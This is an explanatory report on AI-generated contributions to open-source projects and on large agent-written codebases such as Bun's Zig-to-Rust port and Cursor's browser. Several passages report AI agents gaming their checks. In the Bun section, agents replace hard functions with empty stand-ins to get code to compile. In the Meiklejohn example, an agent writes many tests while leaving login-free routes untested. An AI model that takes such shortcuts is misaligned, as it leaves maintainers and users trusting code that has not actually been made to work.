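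The search favoured critics, because people who are happy with AI-written code rarely call it slop. Baltes and colleagues also excluded one thread about successful uses of AI that didn't treat slop as a problem. The result is a good catalogue of complaints, but it can't show how common they are or whether the benefits outweigh them. It also predates the 2026 surge in agent pull requests.

Many of the complaints seem to come from paid jobs, not volunteer projects. In one post, six reviewers split the review of 30 pull requests a day. Other posters blame managers who insist on AI tools. A company can tell the author of a bad pull request to fix it, or give reviewers more time. A volunteer maintainer can do neither, but is freer to close a stranger's submission.

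### Reviewers' time as a common pasture

In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes and colleagues compare reviewers' time to a shared pasture, an example they take from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 coins but does 20 coins' worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 2 coins, and so gains 8. But if all ten herders add a cow, each earns 10 coins and loses 20, so they all end up poorer even though each decision made sense for the herder who made it.

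Contributors are the herders in this analogy, and they can gain even from small changes. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency", because GitHub displays them on a person's profile and recruiters look there for candidates. Neil now receives pull requests far more often than issues. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security faults, reward contributors more directly. Poor contributions can also harm people other than the reviewer, such as a maintainer who later has to trace a fault or a beginner who copies a broken tutorial.

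The argument fits best where each contribution is reasonable by itself. Baltes and colleagues cite the Linux kernel's security mailing list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Each sender may have meant well and found a real bug, but the duplicate reports didn't help.

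The analogy is weaker in other respects. Maintainers control what enters their projects, whereas Hardin's herders can't keep each other's cows out. Maintainers can close a pull request unread, and GitHub lets them restrict new ones to collaborators or turn pull requests off. This protects reviewers' time but loses useful outside contributions. Part of the dilemma is therefore how to sort good work from bad with little effort, a problem the herders don't have.

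Herders who overgraze a shared pasture also ruin themselves, but someone who sends one pull request to a project and never returns loses little when its reviewers give up. That contributor is more like a factory polluting a river for people downstream. The difference affects which remedies are likely to work. Baltes and colleagues draw their remedies from Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. One of her principles is that penalties should grow with repeated offences. Such penalties can restrain a regular contributor, but they have little effect on the hundreds of people who each sent a single slop pull request.

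Some contributions save maintainers work. A good bug fix may spare them an evening of debugging, and its author may later become a reviewer. Baltes and colleagues recognize that contributions can improve a project if the contributor has verified them, so they mainly propose requiring evidence of this before anyone reviews a change. Contributors would state which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the result.

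A program could do some of the checking. If a pull request is meant to correct the shipping price of heavy parcels to Norway, for example, its new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the fix works. The same rules would apply to code written without AI, so reviewers wouldn't have to guess where it came from. These proposals are still untested, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects that adopt them to measure review effort and defects before and after.

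### Where "one in ten" comes from

A more pessimistic figure than the survey's also circulates: only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is any good. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* attributes it to Xavier Portilla Edo, an infrastructure lead at Voiceflow who also works on Genkit, an open-source toolkit for AI applications. The figure dates from early 2026, when GitHub was asking maintainers how to deal with low-quality contributions. It is one experienced person's impression, and no published count supports it.

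The claim gained authority as others repeated it. Danjou writes that Portilla Edo "put a number on it". Reskilll's *How AI Is Changing Open Source* presents it as something that "maintainers report", in the plural. The preceding sentence in that piece gives Song and colleagues' estimate of a 5.9% rise in contributions, so a reader could easily take both figures for research findings.

Portilla Edo's figure of one in ten is almost certainly too low for agent pull requests in general. Projects in the first version of AIDev merged between 38% and 65% of pull requests, depending on the agent. However, the person who set the agent to work often approved those merges, while Portilla Edo seems to have meant submissions from outsiders.

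The figure is harder to rule out for outsiders. In Afroz and colleagues' data, projects merged about 40% of pull requests from one-time contributors in 2025, compared with a forecast of roughly 50%. If projects still merged half of the human-written ones, the overall rate would be 40% if AI wrote a quarter of the total and projects merged 10% of those, but also if AI wrote half and projects merged 30%.

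## What individual projects report about their queues

Projects differ widely in ways that survey averages don't show. Accurate AI-assisted security reports have brought curl's maintainers close to exhaustion, while the maintainer of the terminal library SwiftTerm is grateful for AI-assisted pull requests. Reviewers at the data-query engine DataFusion and the game engine Godot describe such pull requests mostly as a drain on their time.

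curl has the best record over time, because Stenberg has published figures for years. But they concern security reports, not code. A security report describes a flaw that an attacker might exploit, and the curl team has to decide whether the flaw is real before anyone fixes it. Pull requests were giving curl little trouble in January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and nobody has to read it until they pass. A report written in prose can't be filtered that way.

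### From invented flaws to real ones

In April 2019, curl began paying a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports. According to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024), 73 of these (15%) described real vulnerabilities and 92 described ordinary bugs. Almost all the rest were neither, but the team could usually dismiss them within minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, convincing reports that turned out to be wrong, because they took far longer to disprove.

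AI-generated security reports became common in 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about a supposed new attack on curl's HTTP/3 code. The report included a demonstration and debugger output, but the function it cited didn't exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it.

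Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the security reports curl received in 2025 had proved genuine by early July. He classed about 20% as AI slop, too few to explain the drop from the earlier rate. Excluding them would raise the genuine share to only about 6% (5 out of 80), still less than half the earlier rate. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, though less visibly, and thought earlier researchers might already have found the easiest flaws.

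The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to invent flaws. Brockmeier notes that Stenberg saw early signs on 4 February that ending the bounty might make little difference, and in his newsletter of 13 March Stenberg said only that slop "may have dropped". By late April, Stenberg (2026) was reporting in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

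| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 1.7 | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 | about 5% |
| April 2026 | about 8 | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 5 November 2026 (one automated scan) | 45 at once | 11% |

The April figure comes from Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April, which gives an average of one report every 20 hours. That is four times the rate of early 2025, but it could also be twice the average for the whole year if reports became more frequent later in 2025. An average of about four a week for the year would require about six a week in the second half. This is plausible, since his newsletter of 20 December mentions twelve submissions in one week, none of them confirmed.

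It is unclear how much ending the bounty helped, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Curl's decision can't explain better reports at those projects, so better tools were probably the main reason for the good reports. Ending the bounty may still have deterred some junk reports. Curl continued to receive some slop, and in August it banned a researcher whom an AI tool had apparently misled.

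### The cost of each useful report

A simple formula shows how quality affects the work of finding a real flaw:

reading time per real flaw = reading time per report ÷ share of reports that are real

If 5% of reports are real, the team reads 20 reports for each real flaw, and if 15.5% are real, it reads between six and seven. Its total reading time depends on the number of reports rather than on this ratio, because it reads every report that arrives.

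Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for anywhere from half an hour to three hours. Suppose the average is 3.5 hours of the team's time, and that fixing and documenting a real flaw takes another 10 hours. The second figure is only an assumption for the example. If reports double in number while the share of real ones rises from 5% to 15.5%, the work changes like this:

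| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Real flaws | 5 | 31 |
| Hours spent reading | 350 | 700 |
| Hours spent fixing | 50 | 310 |
| Total hours | 400 | 1,010 |
| Total hours per real flaw | 80 | 33 |

The team finds six times as many flaws, and each takes less than half as much work, but its total workload is still two and a half times what it was. Better reports can therefore make the software safer while leaving its maintainers worse off.

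The time each report takes is uncertain. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation mentions two to eight hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, which is within the range that Stenberg's figures imply. The example also assumes that good and bad reports take equally long to read. Before the number of reports surged, Stenberg found that the worst were the quickest to dismiss, while a good one required studying protocols, reproducing the fault and arguing about its severity. AI has made reproducing the fault easier, since reports now often include a working demonstration of it.

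The table also leaves out ordinary bugs, which need fixing too. They made up 19% of reports up to October 2024 and about 43% for much of 2026. Their share was even higher among the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in November from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last included a suggested change that would have created the flaw it described. The 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with earlier ones, because curl had become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability.

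Even a valid finding may be of little use. Stenberg says AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into, sometimes by combining options in ways nobody would in practice. He is considering leaving the scanning programme if its findings remain this minor.

But the same service had already helped find the first curl vulnerability rated "high" since 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an early release in October because of it. A malicious server could in principle use the flaw to run its own code on a user's machine, although Stenberg thinks a crash is more likely. If only flaws this serious count as useful, the team has to read hundreds of reports to find each one, and it can't know in advance which report that will be.

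### The strain on curl's team

In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report per day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg, who had already been working about 50 hours a week on curl, wrote that he was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates.

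The reports also arrived unevenly. Several days passed without one in late April. Then 18 arrived within 24 hours on a public holiday in May, as many as curl had received over two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 May. A team might manage an average of one report a day if they came one at a time, but a team that has fallen behind doesn't know when the next batch will come.

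The security reports also delayed other people's work, even though curl had no particular problem with AI-written pull requests. In his newsletter of 5 June, Stenberg said that the reports had kept him from reviewing pull requests and that he had apologized to curl's mailing list for not merging more of them.

The team accepted no security reports in July. Within days, the maintainers felt relieved and began reviewing pull requests and working on parts of the code they had neglected. This is good evidence that the reports had displaced other work, though some of the relief surely came from taking a holiday. The team feared a backlog in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, and Stenberg still described the rate as rather low in his newsletter the week after. Other security teams he belongs to had seen no real slowdown over the summer.

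The lull had ended by late October, when Stenberg was again describing an avalanche and said that all the key maintainers were overloaded. The team began handling minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people could help.

The number of real flaws also exceeded Stenberg's forecasts. In April he expected close to 50 for the year, and in May at least 60. By November, the team had confirmed 81, almost as many as the bounty programme had produced in nearly seven years. One release that year fixed a 25-year-old flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Curl's users have benefited from these reports, though a small team had to handle them.

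Pull requests can put similar pressure on reviewers, but they are easier to postpone. Ignoring a pull request for a feature leaves the project without that feature, while ignoring an accurate security report leaves users exposed. Stenberg also sells curl support to customers who expect secure releases. Curl's record shows that accurate submissions can overwhelm a team, but it doesn't measure the quality of AI-written code.

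### SwiftTerm: better patches and an AI reviewer

Miguel de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his library involve AI in some way. SwiftTerm lets developers build a text terminal into their applications. In the past, users reported bugs, which he fixed if he found the time, but now they often send a detailed pull request. He says the AI-written fixes have gone from flatly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

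Some of that improvement may come from a difference in the kind of code he was looking at. Many of the early fixes he describes were in other people's copies of SwiftTerm, which he browsed to see what problems users were having. In one copy, somebody had set an agent to work on all the library's open issues but never submitted the results. Comparing private experiments with pull requests that people chose to send would show an improvement even if the models had stayed the same. Models did improve a great deal over this period, so this difference probably explains only part of the change.

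The pull requests De Icaza receives can still need changes before merging, because agents tend to take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. Before reading a patch closely, he runs it through review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which find design faults that he says would take him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to change. If the contributor has disappeared and the fix is important, he repairs it himself.

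His favourable account therefore describes AI-written patches combined with AI review, which he pays for himself, and an experienced maintainer willing to finish the work. A volunteer who can't afford these tools, or doesn't want to use them, could find the same patches much more tiring.

### DataFusion: newcomers ahead of regulars

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion and two related projects, describes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) feeling overwhelmed over the past year by the number and size of pull requests. Many come from new contributors and have long descriptions and a lot of code and tests, but little explanation of what problem they solve. Some people have opened ten or more in a day, which led the project to limit how many one person can have open.

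Lamb's comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. De Icaza has also met contributors who reply this way, and agrees that even an occasional one can be infuriating. But he describes them as an exception, whereas for Lamb they have become a normal part of reviewing.

The delays also affect people who have contributed for years. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the project needed more people to write code. Now it has more code than it can review, and regular contributors often wait weeks for a reply. Larger pieces of work, such as better ways of combining tables, have progressed more slowly than Lamb would like. Lamb admits that starting too many things at once is part of the problem.

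Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and each review takes an hour. If newcomers send four pull requests and regulars send six, the reviewer can get to all ten. If newcomers send 12 and the reviewer reviews those first, the regulars get no reviews. The project loses six reviews of work it probably wanted, even if several of the newcomers' changes are good. A merge rate for AI-written pull requests would not measure this loss, because it affects other people's pull requests.

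Lamb now plans to review work from users and earlier contributors first, which should get them quicker replies. Capable newcomers may wait longer, and Lamb acknowledges that this makes it harder for them to build the track record that would earn priority.

### Godot: suspicion and lost teaching

Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, wrote in February 2026 that AI slop was "increasingly draining and demoralizing". In posts quoted by PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* (2026), he describes having to second-guess newcomers' pull requests several times a day. Reviewers wonder whether the sender understands the code and whether the reported test results are real.

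Some of this burden also falls on people who wrote their code by hand. Verschelde says that when maintainers ask about AI use, contributors reply that they used it only to write the description because their English is poor. Some of them are surely telling the truth, but the reviewer still has to spend time deciding whether to believe them, even if the code turns out to be fine.

Godot already had too few qualified reviewers before AI-generated contributions added to their work, and its number of open pull requests had become a joke in the community, according to its announcement of a stricter contribution policy (Godot, 2026). AI-generated contributions have made this worse, but it's hard to say by how much, because the announcement doesn't give the number of these contributions or the hours reviewers spent on them.

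Godot has reported that only 47 of the roughly 3,700 pull requests it merged over two release cycles (1.3%) disclosed any AI use, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). De Icaza's 80% for SwiftTerm is not directly comparable, because he estimates AI involvement in everything he receives, while Godot counts only disclosed use in what it merges. Verschelde says disclosing AI use makes maintainers trust a pull request less. This gives contributors a reason not to disclose it, so the true share of AI-assisted work could be much higher.

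The strain also depends on what reviewers hope to gain. Godot's reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. If a newcomer puts a value in the wrong file, explaining the mistake may prevent the next one. If the newcomer just pastes the explanation into a chatbot, the file gets corrected but the contributor doesn't improve, so the review is worth less to the project even if it takes no longer than before.

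### Money, credit and real need

Maintainers often attribute the flood of AI-generated contributions to the senders' motives. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a few weeks before sending three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections, which were accurate and harmless, but Neil decided that they had nothing to do with the project and closed all three pull requests without comment.

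Neil partly wanted to avoid setting a precedent. Merging a few typo fixes takes little time, but if they earn people a place on the contributor list, many more people may submit them. Neil inferred the motive from the account's history without asking, and someone returning to programming after several years might have sent the same three pull requests. Small corrections have long been a normal way to join a project, and Godot still encourages newcomers to begin with documentation and bug fixes.

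Credit may also help explain why security reports kept coming after curl stopped paying for them. Public vulnerability records usually name the person who reported the flaw, and Neil suspects that some people report flaws mainly to be named. In the six weeks after the bounty ended, no reporter complained to curl about the missing reward. At Stenberg's talk in February 2026, which Brockmeier covered, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its security reports had risen by 600%.

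Bounty money probably contributed to the rise in reports to curl, but it doesn't explain the rise on its own. HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's bounty, recorded a sharp increase in reports to curl in 2025, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspects that money explains much of curl's problem, but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

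Other senders want to help. Stenberg believes that many people who reported invented flaws had trusted a chatbot and thought they were helping curl. Lamb considers most contributors well-meaning. De Icaza goes further and argues that every pull request reflects a problem a real user has run into. That can't be true of all projects if Neil is right about even some of the typo fixes.

A contribution can be useful even if its sender had a bad motive. The bounty that attracted invented reports also paid for 87 real discoveries. Knowing the motive may help a maintainer guess how carefully the sender worked, but a correct fix is just as useful if its author wrote it for a CV.

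### Why the projects' experiences differ

A project's popularity probably attracts some of the unwanted submissions. Axios reported that AI slop was hitting the most popular projects first, and a contribution to a well-known project looks better on a profile. But Ruby, Node and Rails are popular too, so popularity can't be the only reason curl received so many bad reports.

Curl's 200 automated jobs may help explain why it has had less trouble with pull requests than other projects. Tests help much less with Lamb's complaint that many changes solve no problem users have, because a well-tested feature that nobody needs can pass every check and still take up a reviewer's time.

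Whether senders use the software seems to matter more here. Someone who builds an application with SwiftTerm has a reason to want its bugs fixed and can see whether a patch works. Someone who asks an agent to find something to improve in a popular project may lack both that reason and a way to check the patch. Lamb now gives users priority because they can judge what their agents produce. This explanation fits the contrast between SwiftTerm and DataFusion, but neither maintainer has counted how many senders use the software. It may not apply to Godot, where many newcomers could be keen users who lack the experience to judge an agent's code.

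Maintainers also have interests that could shape their accounts. Verschelde's posts ask for donations to pay more reviewers, and Stenberg asks companies to buy support contracts. Godot refused a fix from de Icaza because he had disclosed his use of AI, so he has a personal stake in arguing for looser rules. These interests don't make their accounts false, and Stenberg's are the easiest to check because he has published numbers in both good and bad periods. The others give impressions of their queues but don't report how much time they spent on AI-assisted work and other work.

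Like the people who answered the Linux Foundation's survey, these maintainers chose to share their experiences, so their accounts can't show whether SwiftTerm or DataFusion is closer to the typical project. A comparison would require each project to report how many submissions it received, how many were useful, and how many hours people spent on all of them, including the ones they rejected.

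## Codebases that agents wrote at very high speed

Unlike maintainers such as Lamb and Verschelde, developers who run agents on their own projects don't have to judge code that other people send them, and a few have produced code far faster than anyone could read it. People who examined some of this code found careless waste on one website and disagreed about whether a week-long attempt to build a web browser had worked at all. Two large rewrites from one programming language to another went much better, largely because the old program showed what the new one had to do.

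### Garry Tan's website

On 30 March 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he and his coding agents were shipping 37,000 lines of code a day across five projects. Two days later, a Polish developer who goes by Gregorein posted an inspection of Tan's blog. QOSHE's *Y Combinator’s CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, lists the findings.

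Opening the site made a browser send 169 requests and download 6.42 MB. The download included 28 of the site's own test files, about 300 KB that no visitor needs, and 78 JavaScript controllers for features such as voice extraction that the home page doesn't offer. The site served its logo in eight formats, and one of those files was empty.

The 6.42 MB is weak evidence about the code, because two oversized images account for about 4 MB of it. A modern format would have cut them to 300 KB, and they don't make the code harder to maintain. The test files and unused controllers are stronger evidence. A single wrong setting may have published all the tests, but anyone who had checked what the site was sending would have noticed them.

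Gregorein put the site at 78,400 lines, about two days' output at Tan's rate, and could see only the code that runs in a browser. The inspection therefore can't show whether the database code or Tan's other projects have similar faults. It does show that Tan's way of working let obvious mistakes reach the public, and he presumably worked the same way elsewhere. He can't have read everything he shipped, because a day's output of 37,000 lines would take 74 hours to read at 500 lines an hour.

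Several engineers defended Tan. Elvis Sun, the founder of Medialyst.ai, argued that checking code line by line is becoming outdated and that Tan's agent would have corrected these mistakes once it had the site's usage data. That might work for slow-loading images, if the data showed visitors giving up. It is less likely to work for the missing image descriptions that Gregorein also found, because people who rely on such descriptions may leave and the data won't show why.

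Tan bases his own case mostly on output. In an interview published on the day of Gregorein's post, he said he was 90 times as productive as in 2013, according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan* (2026). He also argued that when software is cheap to make, companies compete on agency, taste and trust, and that trust matters most once customers depend on a product. By that standard, it matters whether somebody checks the code. *Tokenmaxxing*, an episode of Y Combinator's podcast The Light Cone, acknowledges that many people online doubt his output is possible.

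Faults in the part of a program that visitors can't see may be more serious. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app built by Claude in which more than 25 routes, including those for posts, profiles and live chat, were open to anyone without a login. The app already contained code for checking logins, but Claude hadn't applied it to these routes. Meiklejohn had also told Claude, in bold type, to test every new feature. Claude wrote 113 new tests for features ranging from tournaments to badges, but none for posting.

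### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a developer tool that runs JavaScript outside a browser and installs packages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory themselves. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner therefore had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust.

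He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

The agents took some of the shortcuts that reviewers complain about elsewhere. When Sumner asked for code that compiles, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

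On 14 May 2026, 11 days after Sumner began, the full test suite passed on every platform and he merged about a million added lines. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The commit history supports his account. kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counts 276 merge commits, which is the difference between Sumner's totals of 6,778 commits with merges and 6,502 without.

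Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success. But he is unusually open in his account about what went wrong.

### Why a translation is easier to check

When developers translate a program into another language, they can use the old version's output to test the new one. If the web shop moved its shipping function to Rust, a test could send 10,000 orders through both versions and flag every price that differed. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so somebody has to work out the correct behaviour and write tests for it.

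Bun was especially well placed for the port because its tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself uses. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner says the port didn't skip or delete any tests, which would have been the easiest way for an agent to make the suite pass.

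This kind of check also preserves old mistakes, so both versions of the shipping function would charge 49 for an order with no recorded weight. It misses any difference that no test covers, too. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) notes that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

Both weaknesses appeared together in Bun's port from Zig to Rust. The Zig code could write just past the end of a list, and the port copied this error. An agent had also left a temporary number in the Rust code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which exposed the old error.

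### What broke in Bun, and what improved

By 8 July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked before the port but not after), all of which he says the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something the programmer expects is true. The Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, which ran in every version of the program. The Rust line looked almost identical, so a person comparing the two could easily have approved the change. But Rust removes this type of assertion from the version that users receive, and that also removed the step that added the file. Automatic page reloading broke for some users, while the developers' own version still worked.

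Sumner also counts 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. In one test, 2,000 builds in a row used 609 MB of memory instead of about 6.7 GB. These improvements are not all due to the port, because the team also improved its tools for finding leaks and fixed the leaks it found. Subtracting 19 from 128 would be misleading, since the 19 are only the regressions that someone had noticed within two months. At that point the Rust version was available only as a preview, with no numbered public release.

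The Rust version had already had one large trial, however, in Claude Code, which has run on it since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that barely anyone noticed the switch. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. This is good evidence that the port works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but weaker evidence that the rest works.

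Critics have focused on Rust's "unsafe" keyword, which marks code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. According to besthub.dev's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, they contrast more than 13,000 uses in Bun with 73 in a comparable project written purely in Rust. Sumner replies that Bun relies on large C and C++ libraries and that every call into them needs the keyword. Unsafe code makes up about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, and 78% of the unsafe blocks are one line long.

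His explanation is reasonable, and the comparison with a pure Rust project is harsh. The Zig code offered no such guarantee anywhere, so the port is still an improvement. But the number also shows that the agents translated Bun's old design without rethinking it. Sumner chose this so that people who knew the Zig code would recognize the Rust code, and he plans to clean it up gradually.

Critics also object that AI both wrote and reviewed the code. Sumner read a lot of it himself, but mainly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching errors. At 500 lines an hour, reviewing a million lines would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

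### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub used its own agents to move the Copilot runtime, the program that runs agent sessions and their tools, from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes this as a rewrite that wasn't affordable before agents. The new codebase is about the same size as Bun, but the team worked much more slowly.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
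|---|---|---|
| Rust code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Developer's estimate without agents | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |
| Route into the main code | all at once | 128 pull requests |

The Copilot team replaced one component per pull request and, according to Engineer's Codex, shipped 135 releases along the way. If a release broke something, the team had only a few recent changes to check. Sumner rejected this approach because it requires writing, and later removing, temporary code that connects the old and new parts.

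GitHub advertised the port of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the port and spent about three weeks of his own time on it, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages.

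InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also mentions human review. But 800,000 lines in 128 pull requests averages 6,250 lines per pull request, and reading that many at 500 lines an hour would take more than 12 hours. Jovanović notes that no human read all of the code.

In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate program. The speed benefits users, but the benchmarks don't measure how easy the code will be to change.

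Both ports came from people who already controlled the code, so no volunteer had to review a million lines of code from a stranger. The ports also had unusual advantages. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* argues that repeating Bun's success takes a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. It quotes Hashimoto, who considers the $165,000 an "incredible deal" but adds that the model is best at focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

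Plenty of old software lacks such tests, and the people who understood it may have left. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen quotes a Microsoft job advertisement's goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" and calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a multi-million-line system within months. Sumner has since met the advertised ratio in less than half the time. His result makes the goal look achievable for well-tested programs whose authors are still around, but it does little to resolve the worry about neglected systems in banks and governments.

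### Testing instead of reading

If nobody can read the code, tests have to catch more of the bugs. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed, as long as programs constantly test it with randomly varied inputs. Luu previously worked at the processor company Centaur, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock and engineers didn't review each other's code by default. Luu says users encountered fewer than one significant bug a year.

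People produced that record, and roughly half of them were specialist test engineers. Luu, like Meiklejohn, finds that models write poor tests without detailed guidance. Even random testing programs written by a model tend to miss basic cases, though they often find serious bugs within minutes. Luu also warns that when agents ship hundreds or thousands of pull requests a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

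Random tests can constrain a program's behaviour very well, but they don't stop an agent from copying the same logic into five files.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that agents had built a web browser in a week without human help. He wrote that it "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a "judge" agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

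Published figures for its size vary widely. Truell gave three million lines. Cursor reported over a million in its own write-up, quoted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Willison later put it at about 1.6 million. The counts may come from different days or cover different sets of files, but figures that vary this much are a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

Truell reported that simple websites rendered quickly and mostly correctly, but acknowledged that the browser was far behind the engines used in Chrome and Safari. Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, took the browser as proof that agents can produce broken software at scale, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Red Hot Cyber (2026) reports that some people got the code to compile only after fixing bugs, while others succeeded after rereading the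 build instructions.

A developer known as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a competing browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that it displays ordinary web pages. Truell had described his browser's rendering engine as "from-scratch", but whether that phrase is accurate depends on how much a project borrows from existing libraries. The smaller browser uses no outside Rust libraries, but it leaves the drawing of images and text to the operating system.

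By Willison's count, Cursor's browser has 80 times as many lines. Cursor's agents also attempted a JavaScript engine, which takes a lot of code, so not all of the difference is waste. Still, Willison (2026) had expected a browser to need millions of lines and a complicated system of agents, and concluded that a talented engineer with one agent was enough for "a very solid basic renderer". Apparently, far less generated code is needed when a person decides what to build and what to leave out.

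### A close reading of CCMenu

Erik Doernenburg of the consultancy Thoughtworks examined a much smaller amount of code much more carefully in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (2026). He asked agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether a project's automated builds have passed. The program could already read results from GitHub, a similar service.

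CCMenu can send an access token, a kind of password, with its requests, but public projects don't need one. The program is written in Swift, which uses a question mark to show that a value may be missing. `String?` means "text or nothing", and the compiler makes programmers handle both cases. The existing GitHub code correctly treated the token as optional, but the agent's GitLab code made it compulsory. The mistake surfaced only when another part of the program had no token to pass.

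```swift
// The agent's function: a token is required
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest

// The agent's repair, at every place that calls it
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// Doernenburg's repair: a token is optional
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
```

The agent's repair sends an empty string when there is no token. The program compiles and more or less works, but it now has two ways to represent a missing token, and every future developer has to know about both. Doernenburg's repair adds one question mark and leaves the calls unchanged.

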